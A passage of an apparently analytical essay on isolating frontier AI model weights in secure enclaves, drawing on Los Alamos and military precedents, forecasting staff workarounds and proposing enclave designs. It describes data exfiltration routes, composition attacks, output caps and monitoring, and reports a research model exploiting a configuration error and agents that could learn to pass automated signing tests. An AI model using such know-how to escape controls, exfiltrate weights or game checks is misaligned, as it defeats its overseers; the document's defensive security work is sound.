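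Some teams had already found ways to need fewer approvals. In 2018 Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, obtained a continuous authorization. Under this arrangement, officials approve the team, its platform and its automated tests, and releases that pass those tests can go into use without separate approval. The Air Force's Platform One later offered a similar shortcut for packages through Iron Bank, a repository of software that its staff have already hardened and scanned.

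A pipeline can help even people who never use it. If it took over 30 of the 90 daily requests in the earlier queueing example, the mean wait for the other 60 would fall from 69 minutes to about four minutes. The saving depends on the pipeline catching what a human reviewer would have caught.

The Defense Department extended continuous authorization in 2022, on conditions that included constant monitoring and a secure development process. By 2025, seven years after Kessel Run's success, this approach had still not fixed slow approvals for the department as a whole, so its chief information officer launched another initiative, the Software Fast Track.

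We also can't tell from faster releases whether programmers had been evading the old process, or whether they stopped. Much military software starts on unclassified machines and moves to the classified network when it is ready. This works for a planning tool that developers can test with made-up data, but much less well for exploratory interpretability.

### Analysts who work inside secure data services

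Secure research data services come closest to an enclave's basic arrangement, in which people work on protected data and take away only results. The UK's Office for National Statistics runs one, the Secure Research Service, where accredited researchers analyse detailed records about people and businesses in a controlled environment. Researchers can't remove a table or chart themselves, and staff must first check that nobody could use it to identify a person or company.

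OpenSAFELY, a system set up in 2020 for studying English health records, keeps analysts further from the data. They write and test their code on dummy records. The system then runs the code on the real records, which analysts can't browse, and publishes a log of what it ran. Trained checkers review the output before release. This setup is very close to the SL5 draft's ban on interactive coding, and it has supported serious research, including a 2020 study of COVID-19 deaths that covered about 17 million adults.

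Epidemiologists had good reasons to accept these limits. They couldn't get such data any other way, their questions were often clear in advance, and the answer to a question about 17 million people may fit in one table. A researcher looking for an unexplained pattern inside a model also can't get the data any other way, but has no clear question in advance and can't expect the answer to fit in one table. OpenSAFELY is therefore good evidence that strict rules can work for planned analysis, but weak evidence about exploration.

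UK Biobank holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers. For years it sent copies to approved researchers around the world and relied largely on contracts to control what they did next. It opened an online analysis platform in 2021 and has since made that the standard way to use the data. Like Los Alamos, it replaced portable copies with central access. But Los Alamos could collect and destroy its disks, while UK Biobank has to trust former recipients to delete files on their own machines. An AI lab that closes an enclave after years of looser practice will face some of the same trouble with old checkpoints.

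Output checkers look for different things than an enclave's guards do. The checkers worry about a table cell that describes two patients, and a few kilobytes can cause a breach, so a cap on volume would not help them. Human checking also depends on outputs being few and small, so it could not keep up with thousands of agents that each produce a million tokens a day.

### Whether rules lasted longer when work could stay inside

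| Case | Rule | Work it obstructed | Response | What managers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Discuss work only within compartments | Solving problems across groups | Scientists demanded a colloquium | Admitted scientists, excluded technicians | Colloquium lasted; limits between sites remained |
| Los Alamos shutdown, 2004 | Stop using removable media until approved | Classified computing and weapons tests | Exceptions, work at other sites, overtime | Put media in 20 staffed libraries | Most programmes recovered within about a year |
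| Los Alamos vault room, to 2006 | Disable ports, use only approved devices | Scanning an archive | Unapproved scanners, open computer racks | Secured ports after the theft | Rule went unenforced for seven years |
| Los Alamos diskless computing, 2008 | No writing to media in offices | Moving classified files | Requests for exemptions | Expanded the network, opened a staffed vault | Tracked media fell 95%; network still had weaknesses |
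| Classified software | Approve packages and releases | Frequent updates | Teams sought approval for whole pipelines | Continuous authorization, pre-checked packages | Faster for some teams; effect on evasion unknown |
| Secure research data | Work inside, staff check outputs | Taking data and results away | Planned analyses, code tested on dummy data | Central platforms in place of copies | Large studies are possible; design alone can't show the rate of evasion |

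The best comparison is within Los Alamos, where the staff, the subject and much of the management stayed the same. The 1999 order required staff to block a route for transferring data, but in many rooms nobody had done so by 2006. The later effort gave them a network and a staffed vault to use instead, and the number of disks fell sharply. This is consistent with rules lasting longer when people can do their work inside the closed environment.

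Three other changes around the same time could each have produced compliance for a few years, even without a better network. A new company took over the laboratory in June 2006, the Energy Department penalized both the old and new operators, and the secretary's order carried a deadline. In 2008, GAO worried that compliance might be temporary, since most of the planned actions were due to finish that December. The audits end in 2009, about a year after the diskless deadline, which is too soon to tell whether the rule lasted.

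The answer is a tentative yes for how quickly people adopt a rule, but the evidence is too thin to say the same about how long they keep it. I would put more weight on a narrower pattern. Staff accepted a closed environment more readily when it contained the tools for the next step of their work, and they improvised when it lacked something too small to appear on a list of major research transfers, such as a scanner or someone to restart a computer.

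Los Alamos may also be worse than average. The federal manager who arrived there in 2004 said its safety culture was less rigorous than at other Energy Department sites, and auditors went back repeatedly because of the scandals. They would have written far less about unlocked racks at a laboratory with the same rules and no famous thefts.

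## Adjusting the record to AI labs and stating the forecast

The record of closed networks gives a forecaster only a starting point, because AI researchers are not soldiers or weapons designers. The forecaster can use that record through reference-class forecasting, which means taking a rate from similar past cases, adjusting it for named differences from the new case, and stating a range. Naming each difference lets a critic dispute one adjustment without discarding the whole forecast.

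The adjustments are easiest to make in odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. About 12 percent of SIPRNet machines could still write to removable media less than four months after the ban, so the odds were 0.12 ÷ 0.88, or 0.136. If some difference doubles the odds, 12 percent becomes 21 percent, and a second doubling makes it 35 percent. Repeatedly doubling the percentage itself would eventually give an answer above 100.

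For an enclave, the 12 percent figure helps forecast only how many systems will end up exempt. It is much easier to predict whether a lab will grant any standing exception, because the base rate for large organisations is close to 100 percent. The military still keeps lists of people who may transfer data, and the wartime colloquium at Los Alamos became a weekly tradition. It is therefore more useful to forecast which teams will get an exception and how soon.

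Nobody has published a count of shadow channels, so the forecast has no starting rate for them. Even if nearly everyone follows the rules, a big lab will probably have at least one. Suppose 200 researchers work with the enclave and each has a 1 percent chance of opening a shadow channel in a year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 percent. Colleagues copy each other, so cases cluster, which lowers that figure. A case also can't be confirmed until the lab finds the channel. If the lab finds half of them, the chance of at least one confirmed case is 63 percent rather than 87 percent, so a lab with poor monitoring will look better than it is.

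### What raises and lowers the pressure

SIPRNet's exceptions were mostly in the war zones, where delay did the most harm. At a lab racing a competitor to release a model, nearly every team that handles the weights can claim that kind of urgency, and the managers who grant exceptions are probably also responsible for meeting the release date.

Lab staff also have more bargaining power than soldiers because, unlike soldiers, they can resign within a week over a transfer rule they dislike, perhaps to work for a competitor. They face lighter penalties too. The Air Force threatened its staff with court martial, while a researcher who keeps an unregistered copy of her logs to save time mostly risks her job. Congress may give other controls some legal force. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill that would require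 AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. Such a law would bind the company but do little to deter an impatient researcher.

AI agents, which can each generate requests all day, have no military precedent. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the company's internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown its traditional methods of controlling and monitoring access. The same post describes a backlog in reviewing reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks that reward a model for succeeding and are part of how Anthropic trains its models. By spring 2026 its teams were producing these environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to judge each one that the automated checks flagged. Some reviewers dismissed real problems as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer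 than they should have.

Those reviewers were checking the quality of training tasks, and nobody was waiting on them to move data out of an enclave. Still, this is the best public evidence that human review at an AI lab can fail when there is too much to review, as predicted in the queueing example.

Several differences favour the lab. SIPRNet linked about 2,000 locations under many commands, whereas the SL5 draft keeps each enclave in one facility under one management. Labs also employ people who can build a better approved route in weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and required each team to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work. Most teams had met them by early summer. Finally, a lab can put its heaviest data work inside the enclave, which a patrol base in Afghanistan could not do.

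The table expresses these differences as multipliers for the share of systems that will be exempt after a year. The multipliers are judgements, and readers who disagree with one can replace it.

| Difference from the military case | Multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|
| Most teams can claim urgency because of release races | 2 |
| Staff can leave and face lighter penalties | 1.25 |
| Agents generate requests | 1.5 |
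| Few sites, under one management | 0.6 |
| Engineers can build better approved routes | 0.6 |
| Heavy data work can move inside | 0.5 |

Together the rows multiply the odds by 0.675, which lowers the probability from 12 percent to about 8 percent. Using only the first three rows gives 34 percent, and using only the last three gives 2 percent. The differences roughly cancel out, but they leave a much wider range than the single military figure suggests. The last two rows overlap, because moving work inside takes the same engineers who would build the better routes, so the estimate may be a little low.

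### How Anthropic's written rules changed

A lab can keep exceptions rare by loosening the rule itself, so a forecaster also needs to know how often labs do that. Anthropic offers the best record because it publishes old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do.

One disputed change concerns employees. The policy's ASL-3 Security Standard lists the attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing the weights of its more dangerous models. Until May 2025, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, excludes all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders. The standard still covers employees, but a footnote now limits the commitment to those who don't have, and can't request, access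 to systems that process weights.

Anthropic gave reasons for each danger that triggers the standard. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and thought this more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It therefore thought the few employees able to steal a model would not change that risk much. For models that could automate a junior researcher's job, it saw the main danger as sabotage by the AI system inside the company, which generally requires no theft.

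Critics outside the company objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement about a week before announcing that it had met it. The policy doesn't define a system that processes weights, so the exclusion might cover a large share of technical staff. Criminal hackers also commonly take over employees' accounts, so a lab that can't defend against an employee may not be able to defend against these hackers either. Some critics suspected that Anthropic's defences would not have met the old requirement, though they conceded that temporary measures could have kept the company compliant.

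People at Anthropic replied that the company was highly protected against the groups still in scope, and that it would treat a theft by someone out of scope as a security incident too. Anthropic (2026) calls the change minor in its public list of revisions.

The critics have the stronger case on timing. Anthropic had issued another version of the policy only six weeks earlier, which included the same two dangers, and had not changed the wording on insiders. But nothing public shows that the company switched off a control or that any researcher evaded one. The episode is evidence that a written standard can change when a deadline approaches. The change also matters because it affected staff who work close to the weights, whom an enclave's rules would restrict most.

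A smaller revision followed the same pattern with less controversy. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. The company argued that the shorter interval made tests rushed, which may well be true, just as weekly disk counts at Los Alamos may have been better than daily ones.

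The February 2026 rewrite went much further. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy implied that Anthropic would pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The new version drops that commitment. It also moves RAND's Security Level 4, the first level with hardware limits on output, from the company's own future obligations to its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

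Anthropic argued mainly that if it slowed down to add safeguards and others didn't, less careful developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The company also thought the old policy discouraged honesty, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger burdensome measures or a pause.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and then warmed to it. They had never thought a pause was likely, and a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. They prefer an honest policy to a commitment the company would not follow. Still, they think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

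The argument about competition applies almost word for word to a weight enclave, which would slow the lab that builds it but not its rivals. In one clause, however, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is more effective and costs about the same, so if a lab made an enclave cheap to run, others might copy it.

Between September 2023 and May 2026, Anthropic revised the policy seven times, and three of the revisions narrowed a security commitment. Besides the two changes above, the October 2024 version removed a promise to protect less capable models against attempts to copy them by training on their outputs. Three changes in 32 months is about one every 11 months. If such changes occur at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in a given year is 67 percent. Three events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and if the true rate is half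 or double that, the chance is 43 or 89 percent. All three changes were to a published policy, which is easier to edit than a hardware cap.

### The restrictions of 2026

In the six months after the rewrite weakened its written commitments, Anthropic still halted its own work several times. In April its security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. Fortune (2026) describes the result as cutting off most outbound internet traffic. Any exceptions to the default would explain why Fortune wrote "most" rather than "all", but neither account gives a number.

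OpenAI tightened its rules later and more abruptly. It had given one service limited internet access, and in July that service became a route out of the company's research environment. OpenAI then paused its frontier models in research jobs that could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it restored a narrower way to run code fairly quickly and then reviewed each type of job individually. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety and alignment research had priority.

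| Company | What stopped | For how long | What was different afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All changes to production training environments | About a month from April | Every repaired environment needed a new certificate |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks in summer | Most resumed with a new automatic monitor; some stayed on hold |
| OpenAI | Research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access | Varied by job, from July | Stronger isolation for untrusted code |
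| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Wider monitoring, hardened systems |
| OpenAI | Its largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | No live internet access during training |

The companies lifted most of the stoppages within weeks but kept the new restrictions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted under the new requirements while some smaller experiments stayed on hold. The last row is the clearest case. After a research model exploited a configuration error in September, OpenAI stopped work for 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* recounts, and resumed under a stricter rule. Models that need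 to practise browsing now use an offline store of indexed and cached web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. OpenAI followed the Los Alamos pattern at a much faster pace, removing a risky connection and giving people an internal substitute.

OpenAI admits that securing its research systems brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used for the inference being monitored. A company that accepts these burdens while racing its competitors is more willing to restrict itself than its critics might have predicted.

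There are good reasons not to read too much into this. The companies were mainly worried about what their own models might do on the internet, and none of these measures caps how much data can leave an enclave. The measures are all less than a year old, while the Los Alamos order on disk ports went unenforced for seven years. Neither company mentions researchers evading the new rules, but a company is unlikely to admit that in a public post meant to reassure people.

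### Whether labs will isolate the weights, and at what speed

Some people with experience in formal security doubt that any lab will adopt isolation as strict as SL5. They have seen organisations ask for the highest level of assurance, refuse it after learning what it requires, and then install something weaker and treat it as equivalent. Anthropic's rewrite supports their doubt. Holden Karnofsky, who led it, claimed that standards like SL5 aren't currently possible and stressed how much effort even ASL-3 had taken.

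OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, which weakens the earlier claim that labs will never isolate research systems. The prediction that labs would adopt a weaker substitute has held up better. A lab could announce an enclave with a cap so high that nobody notices it, which would produce few workarounds and little protection. A reasonable estimate is a 15 to 35 percent chance that, by the end of 2028, a leading lab will publicly confirm that it keeps a frontier model in an enclave with a hardware-enforced outbound cap. Like the forecasts below, this is a judgement. The range starts low because a lab that acts alone would put itself at a disadvantage, and it extends to 35 percent because labs changed their systems quickly in 2026.

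Others think the loss of speed depends mostly on when a lab starts. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a short piece for a lab's chief information security officer, recommends doing slow but harmless work early, such as laying extra network cables that nobody uses yet. A lab could also record which websites its employees rely on, with their consent, and find a replacement for each. For instance, staff could have a downloaded copy of Wikipedia and perhaps a separate computer for social media.

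The piece's best argument is for starting early on tools that engineers have to like. A lab can try a rough version of secure access to weights, hear that it is too slow, and improve it while everyone goes back to the old method. If the lab waits until security is critical, engineers will have to use whatever the security team can build in a hurry. OpenAI's experience in August fits this warning, since the company was redesigning research systems while the people who needed them waited.

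Anthropic's experience gives weaker support for early preparation. It began its security effort about three months before OpenAI's July incident and still paused some evaluations and training for several weeks that summer. The company attributes the pauses to having missed evaluations in that effort, especially those run by outside organisations. Preparation can therefore shorten a stoppage only for the work it covers. Letting staff return to the old method during a trial is also risky, because a trial with no end date would let them keep using that method indefinitely.

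AI tools could make working offline easier or harder. Programmers on isolated networks traditionally lose access to documentation, search and help from strangers. A lab can run its own models on the isolated network, and those models can replace much of what its staff would have looked up. Losing other companies' products is harder to make up for, because each supplier would have to agree to install its software there.

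Models can also help with review. OpenAI expects them to do most security work soon, and it used teams of agents to look for ways out of its own research environment. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes, which the company fixed before it resumed training. But METR and Redwood Research found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, as NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports.

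Automation helps more than it hurts only if automated checks settle a large enough share of requests. In the earlier example, four reviewers could handle 96 requests a day. If agents double the daily load from 90 to 180 and the checks settle 60 percent, 72 requests reach the reviewers and the mean wait is about 10 minutes. If the checks settle only 40 percent, 108 reach them and the backlog grows without limit. So a lab should measure what share of requests its software can safely settle before it relies on agents to offset the burden of isolation.

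### The forecasts by workflow

The forecasts apply to a lab that has fully adopted the SL5 draft's rules for a trillion-parameter model. They assume a cap of 340 megabytes a day, at which stealing the weights would take a year if the thief could compress them 16-fold. Under the looser cap of 5.5 gigabytes a day, the figures for agent output should fall by about a third. The figures for interpretability and code changes should hardly change, because most of the difficulty in those areas comes from the coding rules.

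- A standing exception counts if it releases a team or system from the cap, the signing rule, the ban on interactive coding or the air gap. The 90 days start when the rules take effect.
- The exempt share is the proportion of systems used for that work that hold any exception after a year.
- A confirmed shadow channel is one that staff used and that the lab or an outside reviewer documented. A route that an AI agent opens by itself counts only if staff knew about it and kept using it.

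A change that loosens the rule for everyone doesn't count as any of these. A lab has about a 45 to 75 percent chance of making such a change within the first year. The middle of that range, 60 percent, is a little below the 67 percent estimated from Anthropic's policy revisions, because changing a hardware cap takes more work than editing a document.

The labs that choose an enclave will probably be the ones most committed to enforcing it, and the ranges allow for this. A lab's own security team could check every forecast against the lab's records, but outsiders would depend on what the lab publishes.

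The last row covers the whole lab. Its range for exempt systems is derived from the 8 percent estimate. If the 90 percent range around that estimate runs from 2 to 34 percent, the chance of exceeding 10 percent is about four in ten. Its range for shadow channels is lower than it would be if the individual rows were independent, because the same monitoring and managers affect all of them. The ranges are judgements and are not taken from any source.

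| Work | Standing exception within 90 days | More than 10% of systems exempt after a year | Confirmed shadow channel within a year | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a failed run | 60–85% | 45–70% | 20–40% | Idle chips are expensive, and the engineers on call often have wide access |
| Exploratory interpretability | 50–75% | 45–70% | 15–35% | The ban on interactive coding blocks the usual way of working, even inside |
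| Output from research agents | 55–80% | 35–60% | 15–35% | Normal use exceeds the cap, though the lab may raise the cap instead |
| Fast changes to code that touches the weights | 40–65% | 25–50% | 10–25% | The lab can automate testing and signing without exempting anyone |
| Evaluation by outside testers | 35–60% | 15–35% | 5–15% | Testers want remote access, but they are few and closely watched |
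| Sharing checkpoints between sites | 30–55% | 10–30% | 10–20% | An approved route exists, but old copies are easy to forget |
| Training across sites | 15–35% | 10–25% | 2–8% | The traffic is too large to hide, and one big site avoids the problem |
| Evaluation by employees | 15–35% | 5–20% | 5–15% | Most answers fit under the cap |
| Whole lab | 90–97% | 30–55% | 40–65% | One case anywhere is enough for the first and third forecasts |

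## Designing the enclave so that fewer transfers are needed

A lab can reduce workaround pressure before its enclave opens by arranging the work so that researchers seldom need to send anything out. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, interviewed the head of the RAND team that wrote the report on weight security. Nevo described three ways for staff to work with weights:

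- Through preapproved interfaces, staff run only code that security specialists have already tested. A lab might offer 50 of these for different jobs.
- With limited output, researchers send any code they like to a secure server, which returns perhaps 100 bits a second.
- In a sealed room, researchers work freely with the weights on an isolated network but can't take any data out.

Only the preapproved interfaces comply with the SL5 draft, which requires a signature on every program in an enclave and bans interactive coding there. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* is less strict and recommends air-gapped access for the most flexible work. Some employees had complained to his team about having to use predefined code. The draft's stricter rule is meant to stop unreviewed code from altering the weights, since a cap on output only prevents their theft. A lab that follows the draft therefore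 has to build flexibility into its approved tools.

The measures below are ranked roughly by how much demand for transfers they would remove. The ranking is a judgement, and a lab with many agents might put output reduction first.

### Moving data-heavy work next to the weights

Running evaluation, interpretability and log analysis inside the enclave and releasing only the results reduces transfers the most. In the earlier example, the activations for a million tokens filled 3.3 terabytes. Suppose a signed program inside the enclave searches those activations for 1,000 patterns and returns, for each pattern, the 20 passages of 50 tokens where it is strongest. The result is 4 megabytes, just over 1 percent of the 340-megabyte daily cap that the forecasts assume.

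A program can count the errors of each type in the logs and send out the lines around the first failure, which are the ones an engineer usually wants.

The lab has to write these tools and keep them current, probably with a permanent team, and give up chips and storage it could have used for training. Activations for a dataset of 100 million tokens would fill 330 terabytes. The team's speed matters as much as the hardware, because a researcher who waits a month for a new type of chart will ask for the data instead.

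Every new tool also adds code beside the weights, while the draft calls for enclaves to contain only the minimum. Flexible tools are the hardest to approve. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which someone gets data out by combining operations that are each authorized. They suggest having the chips enforce an approved sequence of operations, or allowing only operations that the lab has verified as safe in combination. But they leave open whether such checks are feasible for training or interpretability, so reviewers may be unable to approve the tool that interpretability researchers want most.

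This measure is failing if people use the tools inside the enclave and still ask for the raw data. The lab could count those requests by tool to decide what to build next.

### Prototyping outside on lower-risk models

The draft allows lower-risk models to run outside the enclaves. A researcher can write a new method there and try it on a small model as often as she likes. Once it works, she submits the code, a reviewer approves it for signing, and the enclave runs it on a small part of the job before the whole job. Most of her edits therefore never need approval. This mainly helps people who change code that touches the weights, and engineers who write diagnostics.

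Small models fail to reproduce some of what she needs to see:

- Some abilities appear only in the larger model. Rinberg and colleagues tested two Anthropic models on programming problems and found 44 that the large one, Opus, solved and the small one, Haiku, didn't. Nobody can study how a model solves those problems by looking inside Haiku.
- Some faults come from scale, such as memory running out or thousands of chips falling out of step.
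- Some faults depend on the hardware. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse for weeks. One of them, as the programmer Simon Willison notes, was specific to TPUs, Google's AI chips, so a test on other chips would have missed it.

A lab could catch some scale-related faults with a full-size dummy model, which has the protected model's architecture but random weights. A thief would gain no capability from those weights, but the architecture is sensitive, so the dummy belongs on the SL5 Network. The dummy needs as many chips as the real model and can't show how a trained model behaves.

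The main engineering burden is keeping the outside environment the same as the inside one, because small differences can hide faults. InfoQ (2026) reports on a later postmortem in which Anthropic's tests and its staff's own use of its coding agent, Claude Code, caught none of three faults because staff were using a different setup. In an enclave, the clearest sign of such a mismatch would be a growing share of signed programs that fail on their first run inside, and each failure sends another request to the reviewers.

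The new risk affects the research more than the weights. Researchers may limit themselves to questions the small model can answer, and the lab may not notice because nobody has broken a rule.

Signing still slows down work on questions that researchers can't answer using the outside model. If a researcher makes ten changes and each takes 89 minutes to approve, as in the busy queue described earlier, she waits nearly 15 hours for approvals. A lab can shorten the wait by signing a program together with a range of settings, such as which layer to examine or how many examples to use. If eight of her ten changes only alter settings, the approvals take about three hours. Reviewers then have to check the whole range, which takes longer than checking one version, and a very wide range would amount to letting her run unreviewed code.

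Software could also sign changes that pass automated tests. That would be much faster, but anyone who learned to satisfy the tests, including an AI agent, could put code in the enclave with the weights. For an enclave meant to resist a foreign state, automatic signing seems reasonable only for changes that can't affect how a program handles the weights.

### Reducing what still has to leave

Results are often larger than they need to be. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris the example of a chart, which takes 22 hours to send as a one-megabyte picture at 100 bits a second. Sending only the numbers behind a chart with 100 points takes about a minute, and the researcher's own computer can draw the chart from them. Similarly, for models that produce images or sound, Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the servers that run the language model from those that assemble the final output,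 so that only the language model's output has to leave the protected machines.

Agents need a larger reduction. In the earlier example, 30,000 agents sent out 120 gigabytes of text a day. Thiergart and colleagues propose that protected models send only high-level experiment plans, which less capable models outside the enclave then carry out. If each agent sent ten 2,000-token plans a day, the total would be 2.4 gigabytes, and lossless compression to a tenth of that size would bring it to 240 megabytes. That is under the cap, whereas stripping out the reasoning and compressing the rest left the total above it. This approach works only if the outside models can follow the plans. If experiments increasingly fail because an outside model misread its instructions, the lab has moved too much of the work outside the enclave.

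Rinberg and colleagues measured several ways to shrink text that has to leave the enclave in full. The table applies their ratios to the 12 gigabytes a day that remained after the lab removed the models' reasoning.

| Method | Share of original size | 12 GB becomes | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file compression | About 33% | 4 GB | Nothing |
| Compression with a language model | About 10% | 1.2 GB | Nothing, if both sides compute identical predictions |
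| Short rewrite, then compression | 3.4–3.9% | 410–470 MB | Original wording and some detail |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.06–0.37% | 7–44 MB | The whole text, which a smaller model has to write |

These sizes are probably too high. The study measures language-model compression relative to the size of the token numbers, which take up about half the space this example allows for text. On that basis, the short rewrites would fit under the 340-megabyte cap, but the losslessly compressed text still wouldn't.

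The last method is the least useful for research. A small model outside the enclave drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it. A large model inside can reproduce the questions by simulating the small model, so it sends out only the answers, which the small model uses to revise its draft. On the 44 programming problems, this corrected 38 percent of the small model's failures. When the small model answered its own questions, it corrected 36 percent, so the large model added almost nothing. The questions were often about matters such as error handling instead of the actual bug. The large model could also consult the correct answers to the problems, which don't exist for new research.

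Language-model compression takes extra engineering work. Without special training, the compressor shrank technical text and code only to 28 percent of its original size, but it reached 10 percent after training on similar material. If predictions on the sending and receiving machines don't match, the rest of a message can become unreadable, so the lab should also keep each original inside the enclave until the receiving machine confirms a good copy. If decoding fails often, or readers keep asking for the originals of rewritten texts, the lab is compressing too much.

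Asking the model to write less in the first place is riskier. One of the Claude Code faults InfoQ describes was a limit on the length of the model's output, which made its work worse. One user found that the demand for brevity led the model to skip rereading its sources, and got better results by working around the limit. A lab can avoid this problem by letting the model write at full length and shortening the text afterwards.

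Removing the agents' reasoning creates the hardest trade-off here. It cuts nine tenths of their text in the example, but developers read the reasoning to find where an agent went wrong, and safety researchers read it for signs that a model is pursuing something other than its task. A summary by the same model is a poor substitute if the model may be deceptive.

A year of this reasoning would fill about 39 terabytes, which is small enough for the lab to store inside the enclave. The lab could give researchers a signed search tool and release a random sample along with the full text of suspicious runs. A sample of one run in 10,000 would use about 3 percent of the daily cap. Researchers would still miss the chance discoveries that come from reading widely. The archive would also attract thieves, because a rival could use it to train an imitation model.

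### Giving routine outputs an automatic path

A program can check an output that has a fixed layout, known limits and a small maximum size, and release it within seconds without a reviewer seeing it. Scores, error counts, chart data and the measurements from a training run would all qualify, although the measurements, at 56 megabytes a day, would take up a sixth of the cap.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends enforced formats, quotas, and a "One-in-One-out" policy, which requires every message leaving a model's server to match an incoming request. This prevents a compromised server from starting to send data by itself. Regular traffic also makes misuse easier to spot. Brown and colleagues point out that the load on these servers normally varies a lot, which could hide an attack.

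Each format needs its own checker, simple enough for someone to verify. Building the checkers takes skilled work, but they then save reviewers time every day and help nearly everyone in the queue. Staff or a compromised model could still put other data into an approved format. The cap limits the damage, and files that repeatedly come close to the maximum size are a warning sign. If the share of outputs that need human review keeps growing, the formats no longer match the work.

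A person should review new formats, free text leaving the company, and anything that contains activations. Explaining each decision can also help requesters avoid a second rejection. When Anthropic prepared summaries for outside partners of how people use Claude, its staff reviewed the open-ended ones before release and gave a brief reason whenever they removed something. Among the outputs about misuse, they held back only descriptions of how users had got around the safeguards.

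### Preparing for large transfers and emergencies

Some transfers will never fit under the cap. A resumable checkpoint of 14 terabytes would take 113 years at 340 megabytes a day. If staff can copy a gigabyte a second to encrypted drives, the copying takes about four hours at each end, and a courier could deliver the drives within a day or two. The delay comes mostly from deciding who may pack the drives, who carries the keys separately and who confirms that the temporary copies are gone. If a lab settles these questions in advance and rehearses the transfer with dummy data, its staff will be less tempted to improvise.

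This procedure mainly helps teams that share checkpoints between sites. It takes little engineering, but it uses trained custodians' time and requires transporting a complete copy of the model. If transfers become weekly instead of monthly, the lab probably has two teams in separate buildings that should be working in the same one.

In an emergency, the number of approvals required should depend on the action. In guidance on dual authorization that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST asks organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety needs an immediate response. One person on duty should therefore be able to stop a job or cut the enclave's link, because a mistake would only delay work. Moving weights out should still take two people, however urgent it seems.

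The enclave also needs a plan for equipment failures. The draft requires two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, on every link between facilities. If the devices shut the link when they fail, a fault in either one will cut off a whole office. The draft leaves backup arrangements for them as an open question. Without a spare route, staff at that office would have no approved way to work, which is the situation most likely to produce a shadow channel.

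Nevo wants the US government to build small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them from scratch. These would let staff test the security measures before anyone spends tens of billions of dollars on a full-scale site. In an emergency, they could also securely house models found to be dangerous after training. A lab could similarly open its enclave with one model and a few teams.

Training across sites may have no good substitute. The draft suggests carrying updates between sites once a day, but exchanges would then be about 14,000 times less frequent than in the Llama example, and Scher and Thiergart considered only a hundredfold reduction. Daily exchanges are more plausible for reinforcement learning, the use that the draft proposes, because a second site can spend the day generating attempts with the previous day's weights. For ordinary training, the lab needs one sufficiently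 large site, unless further analysis shows that long-distance encrypted links are safe enough, which the draft leaves open.

### One debugging task in two designs

Restricted access made debugging harder at Anthropic in 2025. The company's privacy and security controls limited when engineers could look at users' conversations, so they couldn't examine many of the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs. An enclave would add its own delays, and its design would determine how many.

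Suppose a training run starts producing errors. To find the cause, an engineer has to answer six questions in turn, including which chip failed first and which calculation went wrong. Normally she would open a memory dump, but transferring it would take eight months. All the times below are assumptions, measured in working hours.

In the poor design, the same four reviewers check every program entering the enclave and every result leaving it. They receive 90 requests a day, and each approval takes 89 minutes, including the wait. For each question, a researcher spends 30 minutes writing a diagnostic, waits for approval, runs it for 10 minutes, waits for approval of the output and reads it for 20 minutes. Each question therefore takes almost four hours. The fix then takes another 30 minutes to write and needs its own approval.

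In the better design, the enclave produces a standard failure report within 10 minutes. She answers the first three questions by reading it for 20 minutes. Once she chooses the settings, a signed tool answers the fourth in 35 minutes. The last two questions need new programs, which she writes in 30 minutes and tests for another 30 on a small model outside the enclave. All the outputs use approved formats and leave the enclave automatically. Automation has also cut the reviewers' load to 60 requests a day, so an approval takes 24 minutes. She tests the fix outside before submitting it.

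| | Poor design | Better design |
|---|---|---|
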